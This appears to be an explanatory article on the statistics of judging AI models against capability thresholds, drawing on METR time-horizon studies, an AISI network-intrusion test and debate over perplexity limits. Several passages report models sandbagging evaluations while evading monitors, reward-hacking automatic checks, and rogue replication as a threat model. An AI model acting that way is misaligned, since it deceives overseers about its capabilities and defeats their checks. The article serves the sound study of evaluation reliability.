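To match tasks to a threshold, a tester must know how hard the tasks are. Exam boards can learn this by trying new questions on large numbers of candidates. AI testers have at most a few dozen models to try tasks on, and if no model has reached the threshold yet, most or all of them will fail the tasks that are most informative at that level. Testers then can't tell from the results whether a task is slightly too hard for today's models or impossible.

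METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a substitute measure of task difficulty. It gets these times mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt each task and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself works.

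In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how well the time humans take on a task substitutes for its difficulty for AI. They used a Rasch-type model to estimate the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from which of 26 AI models solved each one, then compared the estimates with the human times. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range. But between about two and 30 minutes it predicted almost nothing, and tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

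A tester with a threshold at ten minutes could therefore use tasks of three or 25 minutes with little loss, but would have trouble telling whether a model's horizon was eight minutes or twelve. Correcting for the flat stretch also moved some models' horizons outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals assume a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, so they give no indication of when that relation fails. Human time may be an even worse guide to difficulty in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it had little to do with AI success on video-understanding tasks.

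Even where human time predicts difficulty well on average, it can mislead about individual tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results only on the rest, rather than succeeding on roughly half its attempts at each task. If it solved the mixed tasks about half the time, the intraclass correlation is about two thirds, and METR's usual six runs per task give only about as much information as 1.4 independent trials. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

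The formula for item information still holds, but a tester who selects tasks by human time will overestimate how much information they provide. One remedy is to estimate difficulty from AI models' results, as Nguyen and Fithian did, and to set the threshold on the resulting ability scale. After rescaling, their ability estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly. But someone then has to explain to policymakers what an ability of 2.3 logits means, a problem METR meant to avoid by reporting horizons in hours.

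### The ceiling of METR's task suite

A benchmark tends to lose precision at the top of its scale, which is usually where the thresholds that worry developers lie. Hard tasks are expensive to build and to test on people, so a benchmark has few of them, and models solve most of those as they improve.

In November 2025, METR checked how long a time horizon its task suite could measure, as part of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. It then scored a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes when METR left out tasks it suspected were broken or unfair. Leaving out seven suspect tasks raised Codex-Max's horizon by 28%, while the composite's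 rose by more than half, so a few bad tasks distort the estimate much more near the longest horizon the suite can measure.

METR meant the composite as a lower bound on the longest horizon that the suite could measure. It also warned that the figure is biased upward, because the composite uses the luckiest agent's result on each task, and that no agent with a single attempt per task could get close to it. Ten hours is therefore probably too high an estimate of the suite's ceiling.

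METR concluded that Codex-Max posed low risk partly because it thought even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophes it was considering. The level that mattered was therefore above anything the composite had reached. This was tolerable for Codex-Max because the top of its interval was below six hours. If a model had been close to the dangerous level, the same suite could not have shown which side it was on.

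Models reached the ceiling within months. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, even an expanded version of the suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved most of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, compared with less than five times for Codex-Max. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Cotra, who also works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the near-saturation and adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket its ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to set an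 upper limit.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is narrow enough to show that its horizon is above four hours, but not whether it is above 40 hours. More runs on the same tasks would barely help settle the 40-hour question, because the suite has too few tasks about that long.

Adding easy tasks wouldn't help either, and can hurt. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, for a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, the fitted curve was very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A tester who cares about one threshold should check that the verdict there doesn't depend on tasks far from it.

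When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." In November it published results from a new suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well beyond the old 16-hour limit, so the estimate depends heavily on the new, longer tasks.

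Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but evaluators still have to establish how hard they are. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the roughly straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue beyond the tasks METR had. If there were another stretch where difficulty barely rises with human time, a large jump in horizon could reflect very little gain in ability. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. But if the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

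The new suite also includes work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. A task that every model fails can't rank the models, but it can help show that they are all below a threshold, if there are enough such tasks and the threshold requires success on them. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, in METR's account of the November results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

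### From a difficulty curve to one level

A threshold is usually compared with a single number, but a test with tasks of varying difficulty produces a curve. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, describes a simple way to get a single number from the curve. The tester groups tasks by difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, for example 10%.

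Irregular accepts that this loses detail, but argues that decisions often need one number. The lost detail can matter, though. Suppose two models' success rates both fall to 10% at difficulty level six, but at level five one model succeeds 90% of the time and the other 15%. They get the same capability level, although only one could reliably carry out an attack that requires level-five skills.

The chosen success rate also changes the result. METR put Codex-Max's 50% horizon at two hours and 42 minutes but its 80% horizon at only about 30 minutes. A low rate such as 10% makes sense if an attacker can tolerate nine failures, and a high one if a single failure would expose the attack. Extreme rates take more attempts to measure. By the Rasch formula, an attempt at a task with a 10% success rate gives about a third as much information as one at 50%, and an attempt at 99% gives about a twenty-fifth.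 METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the answer.

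## Errors that more trials do not remove

The formulas for the number of trials and the choice of tasks both assume that a test's score is right on average. If a test scores every model ten points too low, more trials give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

Under-elicitation is the most familiar reason for a score that is too low. A model's score depends on how many tokens (word fragments) the tester lets it use, and on its scaffold, the software that gives it the task, runs its commands and manages its memory. A model can also lower its score by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, and may hide that it is doing so. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed one recent case.

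Broken tasks lower the score too, for example when the instructions are ambiguous or the task requires a tool that the model doesn't have. Careless scoring can raise it, because models sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Contamination, where test answers leak into a model's training data, also raises the score. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Contamination could explain some of that 61-point drop, but so could harder tasks, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

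A test can also measure the wrong thing, as when a written virology exam is used to judge laboratory skill. The threshold itself may also be too vague to locate. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its safety framework, if the model can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal." Hardened targets have strong defenses, but the definition doesn't specify how strong, so two careful testers could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

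### How much bias a verdict can absorb

A biased test can still support a verdict if the model is far enough from the threshold. Let $\tau$ be the threshold, $x$ the model's score and $B$ the largest amount by which the test could plausibly understate the model's capability. The tester can clear the model if

$$\tau - x > B + z \cdot \text{SE}$$

where $z \cdot \text{SE}$ is the allowance for sampling error, 1.645 standard errors for a 5% risk. For a verdict that the model has reached the threshold, the condition is $x - \tau > B' + z \cdot \text{SE}$, where $B'$ is the largest plausible overstatement. If neither condition holds, the verdict is unresolved.

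$B$ and $B'$ can be very different. Contamination raises scores, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false clearance, and sandbagging does the reverse. A tester therefore needs to worry only about flaws that push the score toward the verdict's side of the threshold.

For the model in the opening section that was tested without its code tool, the bias is 25 points and the estimated distance is only 20, so the condition fails and the test doesn't support a clearance, even with ten thousand tasks. Now suppose another model scores 5% on just a hundred tasks. The allowance is 8.2 points. Even if a missing tool could also lower this model's score by 25 points, the total would be about 33, which is less than its 45-point distance, so this test supports a clearance.

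Bias also makes precision more expensive. To keep the risk of false clearance at 5%, the tester has to lower the cutoff by $B$, which leaves less room between the cutoff and a model that really is safe. The inverse-square rule becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, p(1-p)}{(d-B)^2}$$

For a model 20 points below a 50% threshold, an unbiased test needs 68 trials. If the test could understate capability by 10 points, it needs 270 trials, and if by 15 points, 1,080. If it could understate capability by 20 points, no number of trials is enough. When the possible understatement $B$ is most of the distance to the threshold, a week spent on a better scaffold may therefore help more than a thousand extra runs.

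There is no formula for $B$. A tester can measure how much the score moves after trying other scaffolds, rescoring doubtful runs or removing suspect tasks, but must still judge what is "plausible". Biases in the same direction add up, whereas independent random errors partly cancel.

### METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a verdict can survive large errors. METR wanted to know whether this model, or models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months, could cause either of two dangers. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and defends the resources it needs to operate independently of humans. METR judged the risk low on both counts. (It did not assess misuse, among other things.)

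METR's main evidence was the model's 50% time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. METR then looked for reasons this estimate might be far too low.

One possible source of such error was how METR treated cheating. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand and scored them as failures. Scoring those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as successes would have raised the estimated horizon by about 40%, to three hours and 50 minutes.

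METR also read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Leaving out these tasks raised the horizon to three hours and 28 minutes. METR points out that this procedure was more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because METR looked only at failures.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
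| As published | 2h 42m | 1h 15m to 5h 50m |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3h 28m | (not given) |
| Reward hacks count as successes | 3h 50m | upper end about 10h |
| Both changes | 5h 15m | 2h to 17h 24m |

The two changes together raise the estimate by 94%, slightly more than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

To guard against under-elicitation, METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond five million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks, and got a horizon of under an hour. Judging by that result, the choice of scaffold can change the estimate by a factor of almost three. METR's estimate used the better of the two scaffolds, but an even better one might exist. If it raised the estimate by the same factor, the top of the published interval would rise to nearly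 16 hours.

METR compared all this with 20 hours, its conservative upper bound on the horizon that OpenAI's models might reach within six months. To find that bound, it drew many plausible pairs of values for the model's current horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, projected each pair forward, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model in internal use 60 days earlier. This pessimistic projection reached 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other projections of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

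The projection had much less room for error than the verdict on Codex-Max. It started from the published horizon, so a correction to that horizon should carry over. Raising the projection by 28% for the faulty tasks gives about 17 hours, still below the 20-hour level. Counting the reward hacks as successes too gives about 26 hours. That correction isn't very plausible, because METR's reviewers considered the cheating unambiguous, but an undiscovered bias of the same size would have had the same effect. The pessimistic figure turned out to be fairly realistic for the industry as a whole. A few months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

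Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was harder to bound. METR thought the model could easily recognize a METR task, and admitted it had no great way to rule out sandbagging. It examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, partly by hand and partly with an AI monitor, and found no sign of sandbagging. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some real ones.

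METR therefore also relied on assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also gave METR confidential information that supported the 20-hour upper bound. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR changed no conclusions because of their review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

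Some of METR's other evidence depended less on the model's honesty. The horizon was in line with the trend in earlier models and with what OpenAI expected from the amount of computing used in training. METR also gave the model and an earlier version of it two programming projects that METR thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The models failed all five attempts at each project. This is useful evidence that the main suite did not underestimate the model, though a sandbagging model would have failed these projects too.

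The claim that 20 hours is too short rests on METR's judgment about where danger begins. To work ten times faster, a researcher can spend at most a tenth of the original time on each task. METR argued that in at least some areas, checking AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would need AI systems that do nearly all the engineering with little oversight. Such loose oversight is hard to imagine for a model with a 20-hour horizon, which would fail half of its 20-hour tasks and, by METR's rule of thumb, a fifth of its five-hour tasks. For rogue replication, METR argued that a model would have to work reliably against people trying to stop it, and that AI agents do worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks. It cited agents that solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

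These arguments are sensible, but the statistical interval doesn't account for uncertainty about them. If danger began at ten hours rather than somewhere above 20, the published interval for Codex-Max would still lie below that threshold, but the interval with both corrections and the six-month projection would not.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a clear result on the other side of a threshold. Two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. The institute had given this network stronger security controls than an earlier one and had not planted a way in.

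Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

Those samples are small, but they are large enough to show that these models can solve this network more often than not. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. Even if the interrupted run counts as a failure, 11 successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below 66% for GPT-6 Astra at 95% confidence.

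The setup error could matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with an attacker's foothold. This bias makes the test easier, so it could undermine a verdict of "above".

Whether the error matters depends on the exact threshold. If the threshold is the ability to take over a hardened network from a foothold, the error doesn't matter, because the models did that. If it is the ability to break in from outside and then take over, the test skipped part of the task, and more runs with the same misconfiguration would not test that part. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the extra access didn't make the rest of the task easy, assuming it had the same access, but they are no evidence about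 whether the Astra models could have broken in without it. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately, which is the right remedy.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models. Part of OpenAI's definition concerns previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems," and repeated runs on one simulated network can't show that a model meets that part. The results fit the alternative criterion, novel attacks from start to finish on hardened targets, much better. The definition doesn't say whether "from start to finish" must include the initial break-in. Someone who thinks it must could still object to the rating, unlike someone who thinks attackers often begin with a foothold.

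The word "hardened" is similarly ambiguous. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an earlier test in which the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets." AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra on a network it considered hardened, and the model succeeded in every completed run. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the targets differed and "fully" may mean a higher standard. But to know whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened targets, readers need a definition of "hardened" more than they need more runs.

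Other features of the test limit what the verdict covers. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team responding to the attack, so the runs don't show whether the models could avoid detection by people. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring capability, but the success rates therefore don't apply to the public versions. Under-elicitation, the main worry in METR's case, is harmless here because better elicitation could only have strengthened the result.

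### Precise measurement of the wrong quantity

A tester can also measure something very precisely that isn't the capability that matters. A proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made on November 30, 2026 raises this problem. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ." They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs respected it.

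Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. To test it, a developer takes $N$ tokens of text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

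A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argued that progress in AI comes largely from training better predictors and published OpenAI's own scores. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

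Loss can be measured precisely because every token is a small trial, so a long text can give a very small standard error. If the losses on single tokens varied by about one unit and were independent, a million tokens would give a standard error of 0.001, compared with the difference of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be larger. Using the same text for every model also removes much of the chance variation that comes from choosing the text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data on the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The precision is open to question, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of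 Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

The larger problem is that loss covers only pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and can make it much better at science problems or programming. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

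Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His figures, as reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), give GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If stricter safeguards became necessary at 135, a limit based on loss would treat the two models alike and be wrong about one of them. Measuring their loss on a billion tokens would not correct the error, because it would only confirm that their losses were equal.

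Mowshowitz points to a similar gap over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have nearly the same loss, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and reasoning.

This bias grows with time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models' score on a general capability index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best such models' score (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs' closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is far from certain that it does. The cap might also change the relationship, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would have reason to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path."

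Comparing labs adds another error, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. A loss of 0.80 at one therefore doesn't mean the same as 0.80 at the other. Testing both labs' models on the same text would help, though differences in how the models divide text into tokens would still need correction. Even a perfect shared scale would omit everything a model gains after pretraining.

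OpenAI's proposal is more reasonable if loss is only one measure among several, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as based on loss "and other measurements." A sharp fall in loss could signal that a lab should test a new model carefully before training it further. But clearing a model on loss alone would require a very wide margin for whatever later training can add.

### Whether a flaw could flip the verdict

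Every evaluation has flaws, so a flaw is a reason to reject an evaluation's verdict only if it could be large enough to flip the verdict.

One way to judge whether such errors matter is to work backward from the threshold. For Codex-Max, the top of METR's published interval would have to be about 3.4 times as high to reach 20 hours. The seven faulty tasks raised the estimate by a factor of only 1.28, so they couldn't make up that difference alone. A tester should then try combinations of flaws, as METR did with its two corrections, because biases too small to change the decision individually can change it together.

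This procedure doesn't handle sandbagging well, because a model that can hide its ability might be able to produce almost any low score. A large estimated distance from the threshold then gives little assurance, and the tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Without that evidence, the result is unresolved, however low the score.

Whether a flaw of limited size matters depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. A 28% correction for faulty tasks made no difference to METR's verdict on a model measured at two hours and 42 minutes. The same correction would have mattered a great deal for a model measured at 16 hours, because it would have raised the estimate above 20 hours.

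## What a wrong verdict costs near the threshold

Models close to a threshold are the easiest to misjudge, and under the inverse-square rule they take up most of the testing budget. But if harm rises smoothly with capability, a model one point over the threshold is hardly more dangerous than a model one point under it, and mistaking one for the other matters very little. In that case, borderline models may not need such precise measurement.

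### Toss-ups in medicine

In *The Toss-up*, Kassirer and Pauker (1981) argued that expert physicians sometimes disagree strongly about how to treat a patient because in some cases "it simply makes no difference which choice is made." They had applied decision analysis, which weighs the probability and value of each possible outcome, to more than 100 problems that experts considered conundrums. In one sixth of them, the difference between the options was too small to matter clinically.

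Toss-ups follow from how the same two physicians had defined a treatment threshold in earlier work. The threshold, as *The threshold model revisited* explains, is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. Suppose treatment does nine units of good to a sick patient and one unit of harm to a healthy one. At a 10% probability of disease, the expected good and the expected harm are both 0.9, so the threshold is 10%. Wrongly withholding treatment at 12% loses 0.2 units on average, while withholding it at 50% loses four. The expected loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the distance from the threshold, so it is zero at the threshold.

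This carries over to AI only if the capability threshold lies at a similar balance point, where the harm that safeguards would prevent equals the burden they impose. If the threshold is too high, clearing a model just above or just below it could do a lot of harm. The rule allows clearing the model below, so a more precise test wouldn't prevent that harm.

### The loss at each true distance

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $c$ for each point of true distance $d$, and the tester simply goes by which side of the threshold the score is on. With a standard error of $s$, the expected loss is

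$$c\,d\,\Phi(-d/s)$$

where $\Phi(-d/s)$ is the chance that sampling error carries the score to the wrong side. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls the loss from choosing the worse option regret. He criticizes medical researchers for designing trials around error probabilities alone, since a given error probability should be less acceptable when patients lose more by the error.

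The table below uses a standard error of five points. Misjudging a model one point from the threshold counts as a loss of 1.

| True distance | Chance of a wrong verdict | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 |
| 2.5 points | 31% | 0.77 |
| 3.75 points | 23% | 0.85 |
| 5 points | 16% | 0.79 |
| 10 points | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| 15 points | 0.13% | 0.02 |

The expected loss peaks at about 0.75 standard errors from the threshold, because mistakes become rarer but more harmful as the distance grows. Manski's earlier *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes the same pattern for medical trials, where regret is greatest at intermediate differences between treatments.

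The curve is different if every wrong verdict carries the same loss $K$, however slight the mistake. The expected loss is then $K$ times the probability of a wrong verdict. It is greatest at the threshold, where it equals $K/2$, and falls steadily with distance from it.

When the loss from a wrong verdict grows gradually with distance from the threshold, the expected loss never exceeds $0.17\,c\,s$, so a tester can cap it without knowing the distance. For a threshold of 50%, about 72 independent trials keep the expected loss below the loss from misjudging a model one point from the threshold, wherever the model lies. Reliably distinguishing a model at the threshold from one a single point below takes 27,000 trials. The smaller test misjudges many models close to the threshold, but its errors rarely cause a large loss. Manski gives a similar example from medicine, a clinical trial that enrolled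 1,939 patients when 488 would have been enough for a nearly optimal choice of treatment.

The figure of 72 assumes that the harm from a wrong verdict rises linearly with distance from the threshold. If it rises with the square of the distance, the expected harm peaks farther out, at about 1.2 standard errors, and large mistakes count for more. The figure also leaves out systematic error, which can make a very harmful mistake likely.

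### When the estimate is at the threshold

A tester may still need more data when a model scores exactly 50%, the threshold. The expected loss is zero if the model's true capability is at the threshold, but the tester knows only the estimate. If the standard error is five points and the tester has no other information, the true capability is on average about four points from the threshold, and equally likely to be above or below it. Either verdict then has an expected loss of about two points' worth.

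For an estimate that lies $u$ standard errors from the threshold, the expected loss from acting on it is $c\,s\,L(u)$, where

$$L(u) = \varphi(u) - u\,\Phi(-u)$$

and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. Statisticians call $L$ the unit normal loss function. Its value is 0.399 at the threshold, 0.083 at one standard error away and 0.0085 at two.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs a million dollars for each point between the true score and the threshold. With a standard error of five points, acting at once on an estimate at the threshold loses about two million dollars on average, compared with about 420,000 dollars for an estimate five points away and 42,000 dollars for one ten points away. Further testing is worth at most these amounts, because they are what a perfect answer would save. That maximum is almost fifty times as large at the threshold as it is two standard errors away. Running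 four times as many trials in total would halve the standard error and, for an estimate at the threshold, save about 87% of the two million dollars on average.

The amount at stake then shrinks as the tester runs more trials. If the original estimate came from 100 trials and the model still scores 50% after 400, a perfect answer is worth only a million dollars, and after 10,000 trials only 200,000. Eventually the next batch of trials costs more than it could save, and the tester should accept that the case is a toss-up. If every mistake costs $K$, the amount at stake doesn't shrink. An estimate at the threshold leaves an even chance of losing $K$ after any number of trials, so the tester has a reason to keep testing until the money runs out.

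Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, also concluded that a test is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, which they calculated from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should order the test and base treatment on the result.

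### Setting an indifference zone

A tester can plan for close cases by setting an indifference zone around the threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a standard way to do this for pollution. Its *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) calls the zone a "gray region", where the answer is "too close to call" and the consequences of a mistake are relatively minor.

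In EPA's example, regulators must act if the average concentration of a contaminant exceeds 100 parts per million. The planning team decides that missing a concentration of 101 would do little harm, but that missing one of 120 would raise the risk to people's health. The gray region therefore runs from 100 to 120. At 120 the team accepts a 10% chance of missing the contamination, and at 160 only 5%, because a mistake there would be worse. A narrower gray region requires more samples.

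MARLAP, a manual that several US agencies wrote for radiation laboratories, uses the width of the gray region to limit measurement error. Its appendix *Measurement Quality Objectives for Method Uncertainty and Detection and Quantification Capability* (2004) allows a laboratory that judges single items a standard uncertainty (measurement science's counterpart of a standard error) of up to 0.3 times that width, if the permitted risk of each error is at least 5%. The 0.3 is 1/3.29, rounded, and 3.29 is the number of standard errors that also determined how many trials an AI test needs.

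For instance, if the limit is one becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) per liter and the gray region extends down to half a becquerel per liter, the rule gives 0.15. MARLAP's example allows 0.17 because it permits a 10% risk of one of the errors. For decisions about the average of a whole site, MARLAP recommends a stricter default of one tenth of the width, because samples already vary across the site and the laboratory's error should add almost nothing to that variation.

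For an AI test with a threshold of 50% and a zone from 40% to 50%, the 0.3 rule gives a standard error of three points, which takes about 270 independent trials. A tester can calculate this before knowing anything about the model because it depends on the width of the zone, not on the model's distance from the threshold. If an early result puts the model far outside the zone, the tester can stop sooner.

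The hard part is choosing the width. MARLAP advises balancing the cost of measurement against the estimated cost of a mistake. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) suggests a more concrete starting point for medicine, which is the smallest difference between treatments that matters to patients. It sets the size of a trial so that the expected loss stays below this difference, whatever the treatments' true effects are. If two treatments differ by less than that, either choice meets the standard. Medical researchers have used differences as large as 15 percentage points for blood-pressure drugs and as small as five for an ointment against infection after minor surgery. The equivalent for AI would be the smallest gain in dangerous capability that would change anyone's mind about the safeguards.

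An indifference zone does not protect against under-elicitation. MARLAP's 0.3 rule assumes that the laboratory has corrected any known bias and that the remaining bias is small compared with the measurement uncertainty, and AI testers can rarely promise that.

### Gradual harm and sudden duties

The harm from AI misuse seems to grow mostly gradually as models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. Better models can raise any of the three, but nothing in the formula makes the harm jump at a particular level of capability.

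Harm that rises smoothly can still rise steeply. When an attack needs every stage to work, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a model gets through each of ten stages 85% of the time, it completes the attack about 20% of the time. At 90% per stage, this rises to 35%, so a five-point gain in the per-stage rate raises the expected harm by more than three quarters. A test with a standard error of five points on that rate can't reliably tell the two models apart, but the tester still can't treat them as interchangeable. A borderline case is a toss-up only if the harm both rises smoothly and changes little over the range that the test can't resolve.

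Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they want this "novel-capability flag" to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. Scrutiny is reasonable, because a new kind of attacker may have appeared. But an infinite ratio doesn't show that expected harm has jumped, because the ratio is infinite even if only one novice in a thousand succeeds with the model's help.

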